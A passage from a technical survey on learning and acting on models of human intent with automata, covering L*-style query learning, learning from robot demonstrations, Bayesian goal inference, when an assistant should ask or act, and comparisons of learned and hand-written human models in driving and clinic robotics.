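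Recording "unsure" as "no" may have worked partly because most sequences in this task fail. A successful sequence must include the charger and avoid lava, so at most 65 of the 256 possible sequences of four coloured tiles can succeed. With the cup and kettle, 11 of the 16 four-symbol words succeed, so "no" would be a poor default. The variant of L* by Stan and colleagues doesn't need a default.

A second experiment tested language models without demonstrations. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo each answered 30 membership queries about each of the seven Tomita languages, given a description of the rule:

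| Tomita language | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 30 | 7 | 1 | 30 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The paper gives identical counts for both models. Guessing would get about 15 of 30 right, so a model that gets all 30 wrong must be consistently misreading the rule. Such errors are the hardest for L* to filter out. The tables in Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' paper show the same number of wrong answers with and without the "unsure" option. They write that the option reduced the error rate by up to 10%, but the rate fell because the models answered "unsure" to one to three additional questions per language, which raised the total.

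A sample exchange in an earlier version of the paper shows how a wrong reading can go unnoticed. The learner asks about a sequence that visits the charger and then the water. The model checks that the sequence includes a charger and answers yes, without mentioning the other two rules. Read literally, the third rule requires drying off before the charger if the sequence includes water, so the answer should be no. If the rule means that a wet robot has to dry off before charging, yes is correct. The model's answer settles this ambiguity without anyone noticing it.

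All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But even a model that reads perfectly can't find a rule the user forgot to write down, and in these experiments only the detour could reveal that rule.

### Running an L*-style loop on robot recordings

DISS and L*LM both start with symbols chosen by a designer, whereas ENAP, the system in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026), starts with camera images and joint positions. ENAP produces a Mealy machine that outputs movements, so it models how the demonstrator acts rather than which results the person would accept.

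A neural network turns each moment of a recording into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups similar moments, without the designer having to set the number of clusters, and each cluster becomes a symbol. A second network condenses the recording so far into another list of numbers, the history vector. Two histories count as the same state if their vectors are similar enough.

ENAP then runs a loop modelled on L*, with a search of the recordings in place of each kind of question:

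| In L* | In ENAP |
|---|---|
| Membership query: does this word belong to the language? | Find every recorded moment with a similar history, and look up what the demonstrator did next and where it led |
| Closedness: every extension matches a known row | Every next history in the recordings is similar to a known state; otherwise it becomes a new state |
| Equivalence query: is the hypothesis right? | Run test recordings through the machine and check that some path through it matches both their symbols and their movements |
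| Counterexample | The shortest beginning of a recording that no path matches |

Pan and colleagues illustrate the loop with two recordings on a 4 × 4 grid. After the same three opening moves, one recording goes down and then right, the other goes right and then down, and they meet again just before the goal. The first hypothesis fails on the shared opening, the second where the routes separate, and the third where they meet again. The fourth hypothesis explains both recordings, so the loop stops. The recordings don't show whether a third route would also have been acceptable.

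To control a robot, the machine supplies the average recorded movement for the current state and symbol, and another neural network corrects it. These are the main success rates, next to those of the best competing system in each comparison:

| Task | ENAP | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated: stack two cubes in either order | 76.0% | 73.6% |
| Simulated: insert a peg | 63.2% | 53.1% |
| Simulated: five steps in a fixed order | 96.8% | 90.6% |
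| Simulated: five steps that depend on one another | 28.2% | 21.9% |
| Real robot: stack a Lego brick | 88.24% | 58.82% |
| Real robot: sort cans into bowls by colour | 94.12% | 76.47% |
| Real robot: move a clothes hanger | 94.12% | 64.71% |

The difference in the first row is about as large as the reported variation, so it is weak evidence that one method is better. On the real robot, Pan and colleagues compared ENAP only with π₀.₅, a general robot model that they fine-tuned for the task. ENAP used 23 million parameters, compared with about 3.4 billion for π₀.₅.

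Each real task had about 25 recorded demonstrations, according to the appendix, which doesn't give the number of test runs. All six real-robot percentages are multiples of 1/17, which suggests 17 runs per task. If so, ENAP succeeded in 16 runs with the cans and 16 with the hanger, while π₀.₅ succeeded in 13 with the cans and 11 with the hanger. Chance could easily produce the difference for the cans (p = 0.34 in Fisher's exact test) and less easily the difference for the hanger (p = 0.09). The Lego percentages can't be read as counts of runs, because that task gave half a point for a brick that rested on top without locking in.

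These results also don't show that the machine is correct. Pan and colleagues judge it by how well the robot performs, and they found that different image networks led to different machines for the same task. With six starting positions for the Lego brick, ENAP built three branches instead of six, apparently because some positions look alike to the camera. This is reasonable for control, but it makes the states depend on the sensors as well as the demonstrator.

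### What is left of L* without questions

The learner can still use L*'s definition of a state, which groups histories together if the same things can follow them, but it can no longer test this with continuations of its own choice. The cup-and-kettle table needs verdicts on 11 words. If the learner has recordings of three successful mornings, *ck*, *cck* and *kck*, they settle only two of the 11, *ck* and *cck*. If it also assumes that people carry on only while a task is unfinished, the beginnings of the recordings supply four failures: ε, *c*, *cc* and *k*.

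The other five words are *kk*, *ckc*, *ckk*, *ckck* and *ckkk*. In four of them, something happens after the task is done, which recordings rarely show because people stop when they have finished. Two of the three gaps left by state merging also involve events after the task is done, as do most of DISS's mistakes. More recordings of the same kind won't help, but a helper needs this information to know whether it could undo a finished task.

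The substitute for the equivalence query is even weaker, because successful recordings can't show that a hypothesis accepts too much. L* is therefore no longer guaranteed to end with the smallest correct automaton. The learner has to rely instead on an assumption about untried sequences, such as ENAP's assumption that similar histories have similar futures.

### Automata that keep track of completed steps

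A stronger assumption can make passive learning much faster. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens assume that nothing about the past matters except which subgoals the person has completed. Each state is then a set of completed subgoals, and the program needs no search.

The program finds the subgoals by clustering object positions. A position that appears often in the demonstrations, such as the place where the red block always ends up, becomes a subgoal and a symbol. The program then reads each demonstration once, adding a state for each new set of completed subgoals and a transition for each new step between two sets. The frequency of each step becomes its probability, which Baert and colleagues interpret as the demonstrator's preference.

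One task was to build two stacks of two blocks. The lower block of each stack has to come first, so there are six valid orders, and the program learned all six from nine demonstrations by a human expert. Four well-chosen demonstrations would have been enough, because together they would include every transition, and the automaton would combine the transitions into the two orders not shown. A robot arm then carried out the task in the preferred order. When the yellow block it needed was missing, the arm used the automaton to find another order and continued.

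Baert and colleagues also gave the same words to a SAT-based learner, which ran out of time on tasks with more than three subgoals. But their own method can represent far fewer intents than that learner can. It records each subgoal only once per demonstration, so, like the helper with four memory bits, it can't represent the aircraft task in which the first and last regions to visit are the same. Nor can it represent an intent in which the order of two completed steps affects what should come next. And an order that appears often in the demonstrations may reflect where the blocks lay rather than what the demonstrator prefers.

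Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, keep the more general method of state merging and add rules about what must never happen. Merging can join the beginning of one recording to the end of another. Suppose someone always fills the kettle before switching it on. If the learner merges the state after filling with the start state, the automaton will accept switching on an empty kettle, which nobody demonstrated. Watanabe and colleagues apply the safety rules throughout learning, so the final automaton never includes behaviour that breaks them. A designer can therefore supply some of the missing negative evidence without anyone having to demonstrate a dangerous failure. The guarantee covers only the rules the designer wrote down.

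### Choosing between asking and recording

Recording demonstrations works better than asking questions for finding successes, especially rare ones like the single correct route in the aircraft task. It also suits people who can do a task more easily than they can describe it. Asking questions works better for learning about things people never do because they are dangerous or pointless.

A sensible rule is therefore to record first, work out which verdicts the recordings leave open, and ask only about those that would change what the helper does. With the three recorded mornings, the helper would need to ask 5 questions about the cup and kettle instead of 11. If the person also confirms that nothing can undo the finished task, the only question left is whether putting the kettle on twice is enough without a cup. If nobody is there to answer it, the helper can still choose an action that does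 little harm either way, such as taking out a cup.

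## Acting on a learned intent automaton

An automaton accepts or rejects a complete record, but a helper has to act while the record is still growing. For the cup and kettle, the helper keeps track of the record's current state by starting in state 00 and applying the transition function each time someone acts. It also needs to compute how far each state is from acceptance.

### Finding the next useful step

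The helper can compute these distances by searching backwards from the accepting state. State 11 has distance 0, state 01 has distance 1 because *k* leads from it to 11, and state 00 has distance 2. A symbol makes progress if it leads to a state with a smaller distance. Only *c* makes progress in state 00, and only *k* does in state 01, since another cup leaves the distance at 1. So once the person has taken out a cup, the helper should put the kettle on.

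This works for a task, where it usually doesn't matter who performs a step, but not for a signal, because a helper that completed the person's double tap would be answering its own request.

### Two intents that fit the same start

Suppose the alphabet also has *s* for fetching a spoon, and the helper has a second candidate automaton, "cup, then spoon". Each automaton stays in its current state when it reads the symbol it doesn't use. After a cup, both are one step from acceptance, but that step is the kettle for one and the spoon for the other. Based on past mornings, the helper gives the kettle a probability of 0.7 and the spoon 0.3.

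Bayes' rule updates these numbers. The helper multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely the person's latest action would be under that intent, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This requires a model of how people act. The usual choice is the noisily rational or Boltzmann model, in which people tend to choose good actions but sometimes choose others. A simple version for automata is

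P(a | q, g) = e^(−β·d(δ(q, a))) / Σ_b e^(−β·d(δ(q, b))),

where g is the intent, q the current state of its automaton, and d the distance to acceptance. The number β sets how reliably the person makes progress. With β = 2, the useful symbol has a probability of about 0.79 and the other two about 0.11 each.

| What the person has done | Kettle | Spoon |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| taken out a cup | 0.70 | 0.30 |
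| taken out a cup, then fetched a spoon | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| taken out a cup, then put the kettle on | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The cup doesn't change either intent's probability, because both predict it equally well. The spoon makes the kettle less likely without ruling it out. In the maze game, by contrast, every automaton that accepted a segment got an equal vote.

The Boltzmann model assumes that people know the value of every option. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) therefore predicts that it will explain mistaken plans poorly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) instead models people as planning a little way ahead, acting, and planning again, which can explain records where someone backtracks or gets irreversibly stuck. The difference between the two models matters more for long tasks than for a two-step task.

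The helper must also avoid counting its own actions as evidence of the person's intent. If it puts the kettle on and then counts that *k* as the person's, its confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.95 although the person has done nothing. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, prevent this feedback by updating only on the user's inputs. A helper's inaction can mislead it too. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes an assistant that takes its own inaction as evidence that the person's goal needs no help. The automata should still read the helper's symbols, however, so that their states reflect that the kettle is on, regardless of who switched it on.

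### Acting, waiting or asking

Suppose that the right help is worth 10 points to the person, the wrong help costs 20, and a question costs 3. After the cup, the helper has four options:

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| put the kettle on | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| fetch a spoon | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11 |
| wait while the person finishes alone | 0 |
| ask, then do the right thing | 10 − 3 = 7 |

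Asking is best here. *Value of Information* (2026) defines the value of a question as the expected value of acting after the answer minus the value of acting now. In this case that is 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than the penalty of 3 for asking. With these numbers, the helper should act without asking only if it is more than 90% sure. If the person is on the phone and the penalty for asking is above 10, the helper should act when it is more than two-thirds sure and otherwise wait.

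Asking can become the worse choice when mistakes are easy to correct. If the person can say "no, a spoon" and the mistake loses only 2 points in total, putting the kettle on is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, which is more than asking is worth. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model assistant that makes this comparison before each step. When users could easily correct it, it often calculated that a question would gain nothing. In a household planning task without such corrections, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. The users in these tests were language models.

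A helper can also do something useful while it is unsure. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a robot whose confidence is below a threshold continues its current task or, if it has none, starts the nearest remaining one. A helper can also take a step that several intents share. Before anyone has taken out a cup, both candidate intents require one, so the helper can fetch it without knowing which intent is right.

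Javdani and colleagues tested this idea with people who used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a bite of food. A conventional system, which helps only once it is confident of the goal, assisted 31% of the time on average and took 29.4 seconds to become confident. Javdani and colleagues' system moved towards all the bites at once and narrowed its choice as the user steered. With this system, people finished faster and used the joystick less, and they preferred it to the conventional one. In an easier grasping task they were also faster but had no clear preference.

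### Combining the automaton with a model of the environment

Distance in an automaton is measured in symbols, so it doesn't show whether the kettle is within reach. For that, the helper needs a model of its surroundings, and the standard one is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions, and a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in s. A labelling function L maps each state to a symbol in the automaton's alphabet.

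The product of the two has pairs (s, q) as its states, where s describes the surroundings and q is the state of the automaton. *LANTERN* (2026) defines its transitions as

T′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = T(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment changes as before, and the automaton reads the label of the state the helper reaches. The helper gets a reward for reaching a pair whose automaton state is accepting.

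Suppose a robot can be in the hall, at the cupboard or at the kettle, and must pass through the hall to get between the cupboard and the kettle. Reaching the cupboard produces *c*, reaching the kettle produces *k*, and reaching the hall produces a symbol that doesn't change the automaton's state. From the hall, the robot should go to the cupboard if it doesn't have a cup yet and to the kettle if it does. A fixed rule based only on the robot's location can't do both. The product of the map and the automaton has 3 × 3 = 9 states, and the hall appears in three of them, so the best move from the hall can be different before and after the robot gets the cup. An ordinary planner finds the route hall, cupboard, hall, kettle. If each move fails with probability 0.2 and leaves the robot where it was, the planner can also calculate that the route takes 3.75 attempts on average.

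The pair contains everything about the past that matters to the task, so a planner needs to look only at the current pair. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (2017) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for having coffee only if someone has asked for it. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020) uses the same product with an automaton learned by asking questions, as in the simulated aircraft work by Memarian and colleagues.

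Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues (2023) write the product into the planning problem itself. In *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models*, they add one true-or-false fact for each automaton state and an extra action that updates these facts after every ordinary action. An unmodified planner can then solve the problem. They use the resulting plans to infer which of several history-dependent goals an agent is pursuing.

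### Adding a safety rule

A designer may want the helper to obey a rule, such as "never switch on an empty kettle", whatever the person's intent. If we add a symbol *f* for filling the kettle, we can write this rule as an automaton with three states: empty, filled and violated. It accepts in the first two. From empty, *f* leads to filled and *k* leads to violated. No symbol leads out of violated. For simplicity, a filled kettle stays filled.

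To intersect the rule with the task automaton, the helper tracks pairs of states, as in the earlier example of never clearing a cup away:

δ((p, q), a) = (δ₁(p, a), δ₂(q, a)), F = F₁ × F₂.

After a cup, with the kettle still empty, *k* no longer makes progress, because it leads to a pair from which the helper can never reach acceptance. The useful step is now *f*, followed by *k*. The rule holds even if the learned automaton is wrong, since the intersection can't accept a record that the rule rejects. But the rule protects only against events the alphabet records, and the helper can't stop the person from switching on the empty kettle.

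A safety rule also doesn't ensure that anything gets done. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person and a robot who both want a diagonal of blocks on a 3 × 3 grid. If each keeps building a different diagonal, they can undo each other's work forever without doing anything unsafe. The paper's robot watches which diagonal the person is building and helps build it. It asks the person to change course only when adapting isn't enough, and it is guaranteed to finish its task only if the person eventually agrees.

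### Planning for several intents at once

The same side-by-side construction can track several candidate intents. For example, after the cup, the helper could put the kettle on and fetch a spoon. The resulting record, *cks*, satisfies both candidates but includes one unnecessary step.

Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, tested this approach on a robot that sets a table with eight objects. From 30 demonstrations, a program had inferred 25 candidate rules in temporal logic, each of which converts to an automaton. The correct rule was only the fourth most likely. The robot's reward was the probability of the candidates it satisfied minus the probability of those it violated, and each version ran 20,000 times in simulation:

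| Candidates kept | States in the combined automaton | Correct runs | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|
| the likeliest | 193 | 9,920 | 10,215 |
| the 3 likeliest | 353 | 19,987 | 4,882 |
| the 4 likeliest | 449 | 19,995 | 4,253 |
| all 25 | 3,025 | 19,997 | 1,962 |

The most likely rule lacked a constraint on the order of the stacked dishes, so a robot acting on it alone failed about half the time. Three candidate rules were enough to remove nearly all the failures. Using all 25 made the robot so cautious that it used fewer than a third of the 6,720 valid orders. The product of those rules with the 256 possible arrangements of the table also had 774,400 states.

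A robot can reduce its uncertainty by performing a run it is unsure about and asking whether the result is acceptable. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.3 to "plate, then bowl" and 0.7 to "bowl, with or without a plate". Placing both in order satisfies both rules, so the robot would learn nothing from the person's approval. Placing only the bowl satisfies just the second rule, so the robot can use the person's answer to tell which rule is right. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), 27 people each taught a robot to set a table with two demonstrations and three such questions. The robot then made no mistakes in its test runs for any of them, although its most likely rule matched the intended one exactly for only 16. The experimenters had told participants which arrangement to teach, so the study shows that people can pass on a known rule this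 way, but not whether they can convey a wish of their own.

### Using a learned driver to design shared control

A person who shares control with a machine can also make matters worse, so the machine has to predict their actions. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, use L* to learn a coarse automaton of a driver, then use it to check when a car should warn the driver or brake. HCPS stands for human-cyber-physical systems, in which people, software and machines act together. The automaton models the driver's strategy rather than their destination.

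The driver is a program written in ACT-R, a framework that simulates human perception, memory and action as a series of small rules. It follows another car on a single-lane road and watches its time headway, the gap to the car in front divided by its own speed. It changes its acceleration by

Δa = k₁Δthw + k₂(thw − thw_follow)Δt,

where thw is the headway and thw_follow the headway it prefers. The first term responds to changes in headway, and the second brings it back towards the preferred value.

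The input alphabet for L* consists of four headway levels. Each output pairs the rules that fired in the simulated mind with the acceleration the driver chose. For instance, after the inputs 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, four rules fire and the driver chooses an acceleration of −2. Hajnorouzi and colleagues used the L* implementation in AALpy and replaced the equivalence query with random walks through the simulation. The result was a Mealy machine with 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and headway level.

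The next step treats driving as a game. A tool translates the Mealy machine into an automaton with clocks and runs it alongside models of both cars, sensor errors, a scheduler and the controller. The controller chooses its own moves, while the driver and everything else may make any move their models allow. The model checker UPPAAL then searches for a strategy that keeps the rear car behind the front one until it reaches its destination, whatever the others do. In principle, the search marks every unsafe state, then every state from which the controller can't avoid reaching a marked one. If the starting state remains unmarked, a safe strategy exists.

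If there is none, the designer can refine the driver model or give the controller more moves. *UPPAAL Meets Cognitive Science and Learning* (Hajnorouzi and Fränzle, 2025) describes levels of automation by the moves the controller has. A system that may only warn has fewer moves than one that may also brake.

In the case study, UPPAAL found a strategy with three modes:

| Mode | When | What the controller does |
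|---|---|---|
| Nominal | no hazard | applies the driver's acceleration |
| Advisory | low risk | prompts the driver to look at the headway again |
| Intervention | high risk | forces an acceleration between −3 and −1 |

The hazard conditions depend on headway and time to collision, with example limits of 1.5 and 2 seconds. As published, the strategy chooses its mode from these conditions alone, so the learned driver model is useful mainly for checking that the strategy is safe.

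The only evidence of the controller's performance is a seven-row fragment of one simulation. In one row, the driver wants to accelerate by 2 at a measured headway of 0, and the controller brakes at −1 instead. The rear car stays at least 12 units of distance behind throughout. But in two of the three rows that are purely in nominal mode, the applied acceleration differs from the driver's (1 instead of −2, and 1 instead of 0), which the strategy as written doesn't allow. A delay between choosing an acceleration and applying it might explain this. The winning condition can also be met by a car that never arrives, so the only evidence that the car makes progress is the simulation.

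Hajnorouzi and colleagues present the work as a feasibility study and say that tests with real drivers are a necessary next step. The safety guarantee covers the 13-state driver model, and random walks may have missed some of even the simulated driver's behavior. A controller that assumed the driver might do anything would not have this weakness, but it would probably have to intervene more often, if a safe strategy existed at all.

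### Noticing that the model no longer fits

The clearest warning is a dead state, from which no sequence of further actions leads to acceptance. The backward search that computes distances also identifies dead states, since they are the ones it never reaches. If the person's own actions lead to a dead state, the person may have made a mistake or changed their mind, a sensor may have misread an action, or the automaton may be wrong. The cup-and-kettle automaton has no dead state, so this warning would never appear in that example.

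Bayes' rule can also miss the problem, because it only compares the candidates with one another. Suppose the person takes out five cups in a row for guests. The last four together have the same probability under both intents, about 1 in 8,000, so the intents' probabilities stay at 0.70 and 0.30. Adding a third candidate, "something else", under which all three symbols are equally likely, fixes this. If its probability starts at 5%, it reaches 68% after the fifth cup.

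Repeated corrections are another sign. If the helper acts only when it is at least 90% sure, and its probabilities are right, at most one action in ten should be wrong. The chance of three or more mistakes in five actions would then be below 1%. A single correction is much weaker evidence, since people sometimes correct a robot that was doing well. A controller can also compare each predicted action with what the person does, as Hajnorouzi and colleagues recommend.

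Once the evidence against the automaton is strong enough, the helper should stop acting on it, keep obeying the safety rules, and find out what went wrong. Asking "Are you still making tea?" may be enough. Where talking is impractical, the helper can look for a change of goal in the record of the person's actions. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that does this while helping someone cook. The robot tracks several subsets of the person's past actions and infers a change when none of them fits any known recipe. It then looks for earlier steps that could still be useful, starting with those that many recipes share, and chooses helpful actions that leave the person to take the ones that reveal the goal.

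In simulations of all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes, this robot identified the new recipe sooner than the comparison methods, even when the simulated cook made mistakes in 10% of steps. In a demonstration with one of the researchers, it detected a switch from a smoothie to a parfait when the yogurt went into a glass instead of the blender. The method needs a complete list of possible goals, so it can't recognise a recipe that nobody has entered.

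If the automaton is wrong but the person's intent hasn't changed, the record and the person's verdict on it form a counterexample, and L* can continue from its existing table. If the intent has changed, the learner should let new answers override old ones, which Ferreira and colleagues' reviser can do.

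## Learned intent models compared with hand-specified ones

A designer who knows what the person wants doesn't need L*. For the cup and kettle, the designer could fill in the three-row transition table directly, whereas L* needed 11 membership queries and 2 equivalence queries to learn it.

A hand-specified model needs no data, so a helper can use it from the first day. The designer can write down the assumptions behind it, such as "this person lives alone", and a colleague can challenge them before anyone relies on the helper. But the model covers only what the designer thought of. A designer who pictures one person making one drink might build an automaton that treats a second cup as a mistake and contains nothing to show that guests sometimes stay.

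A learner could discover the guests from answers or recordings, even if nobody had mentioned them. It could also get them wrong, since a single wrong answer about *cck* made a second cup cancel the first in the learned model. A designer still has to choose the learner's alphabet, and the learner can't learn a distinction that the alphabet leaves out.

Hand-written assumptions can also enter a learned model through the teacher. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi and colleagues criticise earlier formal work for relying mostly on static models of people, or on normative ones, which describe how people ought to act. They instead use L* to learn an automaton from a simulated driver. But the simulated driver is itself hand-specified, so L* only condenses it into a smaller model, which can't reveal anything about drivers that the simulation leaves out.

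### A hand-written and a learned model in a simulated clinic

Lestingi, Bersani and Rossi (2022), in *Model-Driven Development of Service Robot Applications Dealing with Uncertain Human Behavior*, come closest to directly testing learned models against hand-specified ones in assistance. They predict how well a service robot's mission will go using both a hand-written and a learned model of the people, and compare each prediction with test runs. Their models describe what people do and how tired they get, not what they want, so the results are only indirect evidence about intent models.

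The hand-written model has two states, standing and walking. In each state, an equation describes the person's fatigue, which rises while they walk and falls while they stand. The rates follow normal distributions because they vary from person to person. If the robot's controller tells the person to stop, they obey with a fixed probability, and they may also stop on their own. An automaton with such equations and random quantities is called a stochastic hybrid automaton (SHA). A program uses this model to simulate the mission about 400 times and counts how often the mission succeeds within a time limit.

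People may do things that the model doesn't cover, and Lestingi, in the short project paper *Model-Driven Development of Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions*, notes that this invalidates the predictions. The remedy is L\*_SHA, a version of L* that learns an updated model from recordings. Its symbols are events, such as starting to walk or sitting down. Where L* asks whether a word belongs to the language, L\*_SHA asks how fatigue changes after a sequence of events. It uses four kinds of query:

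| Query | What the learner asks | How the teacher answers |
|---|---|---|
| model fitting | Which equation does fatigue follow after this sequence? | picks the best match from a fixed set of candidate functions |
| hypothesis testing | Do the observed rates fit a distribution already in the model? | runs a statistical test and creates a new distribution if they don't |
| knowledge refinement | Are there more recordings of this sequence? | supplies them once they exist |
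| counterexample | Does any recording contradict the hypothesis? | searches the recordings |

For example, fatigue falls along the same kind of curve whether a person sits or stands, but it falls faster when they sit. The model-fitting query therefore returns the same equation for both, but the statistical test detects different rates, so sitting becomes a new state.

Unlike Angluin's teacher, the teacher here has only recordings to answer from. Nobody can force a patient to act out a particular sequence, so the learner has to wait until it occurs. The learner stops when no recording contradicts the hypothesis, but the hypothesis may still be wrong about behaviour that nobody recorded. In one experiment in Lestingi's doctoral thesis of the same title (2023), the learner had too few recordings and missed the sitting state. Its model predicted more fatigue and fewer successful missions than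 the simulations showed, until more recordings were added and the model was corrected.

### Which model predicted better

The six test scenarios take place in a clinic where robots escort patients, carry tools and fetch medical kits. Three involve one doctor and one patient, and a fourth involves two of each. The last two scenarios each have two robots, a patient and two doctors who compete for the same medical kit. These two scenarios differ in who gets the kit first. Patients tire about ten times as fast as doctors.

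Lestingi and her co-authors simulated the first scenario 5,407 times for training. The simulated people also ran, carried loads, sat down and spent time in uncomfortably hot, cold or humid rooms. At about 340 seconds each, these simulations would take 511 hours in a real clinic, or 21 days around the clock. L\*_SHA took about 37 minutes to learn an automaton from them, with ten states instead of two.

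The test data came from 500 runs of the other five scenarios. A real robot took part in three of these scenarios and reacted to simulated people, whom a real user controlled. These are the predicted and observed success rates for the longest time limit in each scenario:

| Scenario | Hand-written model | Learned model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor, one patient (600 s) | 95.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
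| One doctor, one patient (580 s) | 95.0% | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Two doctors, two patients (1,500 s) | 93.7% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Two robots, first outcome (1,200 s) | 95.0% | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| Two robots, second outcome (1,200 s) | 91.2% | 81.3% | 80.0% |

With the shorter time limits, the learned model's predictions were closer to the observed rate in all 18 comparisons. The observed rate fell within the predictions' margin of 5 percentage points 12 times for the learned model and 6 times for the hand-written one. The hand-written model's predictions were too optimistic in 17 of the 18 cases.

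Lestingi's thesis reports that learned models improve accuracy by 2.4% to 30% over hand-written ones. These figures are reductions in relative error, so a large gain can come from a small difference between the two models' predictions. In one of the cases with a 30-point gain, the hand-written model predicted a success rate of 6.5%, the learned model predicted 5.0%, and the observed rate was 5.0%.

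The hand-written model was too optimistic because it underestimated fatigue, and the controller tells tired people to rest, which delays the mission. In the test scenarios, it underestimated peak fatigue for all six patients, while the learned model overestimated it for all of them, which is the safer error for a patient. Across patients and doctors, the learned model reduced the error for 11 of 14 people, and the three exceptions were doctors who hardly got tired. For two patients, the published reductions of 13.2 and 11.6 points are larger than the published estimates imply (6.6 and 3.7), though the learned model is still more accurate for both.

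The learned model also took longer to check. A prediction took between 6 and 92 minutes, compared with 2.5 to 32 minutes for the hand-written model.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hand-written model, because the simulated people ran, carried loads and sat down, and its designers had left out all of these actions. The designers could have added the missing states if they had watched the same recordings, but the experiment did not test a model revised in this way. Lestingi and colleagues argue that people can do too many things for anyone to write an all-encompassing model, and that such a model would take unreasonably long to check. That may be true of a complete model, but a designer could write a smaller model with ten states.

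The designers also determined much of the learned model. They chose the events and the candidate equations, and they decided that an action matters only if it affects fatigue, so the model doesn't distinguish a patient who stops to ask the robot a question from one who is just standing.

Better predictions are useful if they lead to a better plan. In a separate experiment in the thesis, the learned model predicted a 54 to 64% chance that a mission would succeed within 220 seconds. When Lestingi changed the plan so that the patient went straight to the doctor's office, the predicted chance rose above 95%. Both figures come from the model, so they don't show that the new plan works better with people.

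### When the list of objectives is incomplete

An incomplete hand-written model can also make a robot learn the wrong thing from correct human input. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied this with a robot arm that carries a cup. A designer gives the robot a list of features people might care about, such as the cup's distance from the table, and the robot learns how much weight to give each.

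Suppose the list includes the distance from the table but not the angle of the cup. A person who sees the cup tilting pushes on the robot's arm to straighten the cup. The push also changes the cup's height slightly, so the robot infers that the person cares about the distance from the table, and its movements start to oscillate. Tracking several possible weightings doesn't help, because none of them includes the cup's angle.

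Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to let the robot doubt the whole list. In the Boltzmann model for the kettle and spoon, the number β, which describes how reliably a person makes progress, was fixed at 2. This robot estimates β together with the weights θ:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) · b(θ, β),

where b is the robot's belief before the person's input u and b′ its belief afterwards. If the input looks random under every weighting, β comes out low for all of them, and the robot learns little from it. The same reasoning applies to the person who takes out five cups in a row. Whether the intent is the kettle or the spoon, that record is about 41 times as likely with β = 0, which means acting at random, as with β = 2.

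To test this on demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm from a shelf to a table. When the participants kept the cup away from a laptop, a feature on the robot's list, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right objective with high confidence. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, the robot's confidence was low for every objective.

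The method was less reliable when the person stood in a different place. Some routes that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred that the person was protecting the laptop. Only the demonstrations that ignored the laptop revealed the problem. A helper with an incomplete list of intents could likewise be confident and wrong as long as the person's actual intent calls for the same actions as one on the list.

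In the main study, 12 other people corrected the arm as it moved. The robot's model only sometimes included the feature they were correcting. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the desired movement than one that treated every correction as reliable (p = 0.001). When the feature was included, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unwanted learning from the robot that estimated its confidence, but they didn't think it understood the task significantly better. That is reasonable, because the method only stops the robot from drawing a false conclusion and doesn't identify the missing feature. The experimenters had also told participants what to correct.

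More recent systems have the same limitation. For example, the cooking robot that detects a change of recipe still needs a complete list of recipes.

L* doesn't need a list of intents, because it can construct any finite automaton over its alphabet. But this makes it harder to notice when the alphabet is missing a symbol. Bobu and colleagues warn that the more a robot's hypotheses can express, the more likely one of them is to fit the data by accident. Some automaton fits any finite set of consistent answers, so a missing symbol may show up as contradictory answers or as a state that nobody can explain.

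A hand-designed memory can also be incomplete. In the simulated aircraft experiment, for example, the four bits of memory couldn't record a second visit to the same region.

### A readable model can still be misunderstood

Siu and colleagues found that people are poor at spotting mistakes in a formal model, so reviewers cannot be relied on to catch an omission. In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples.

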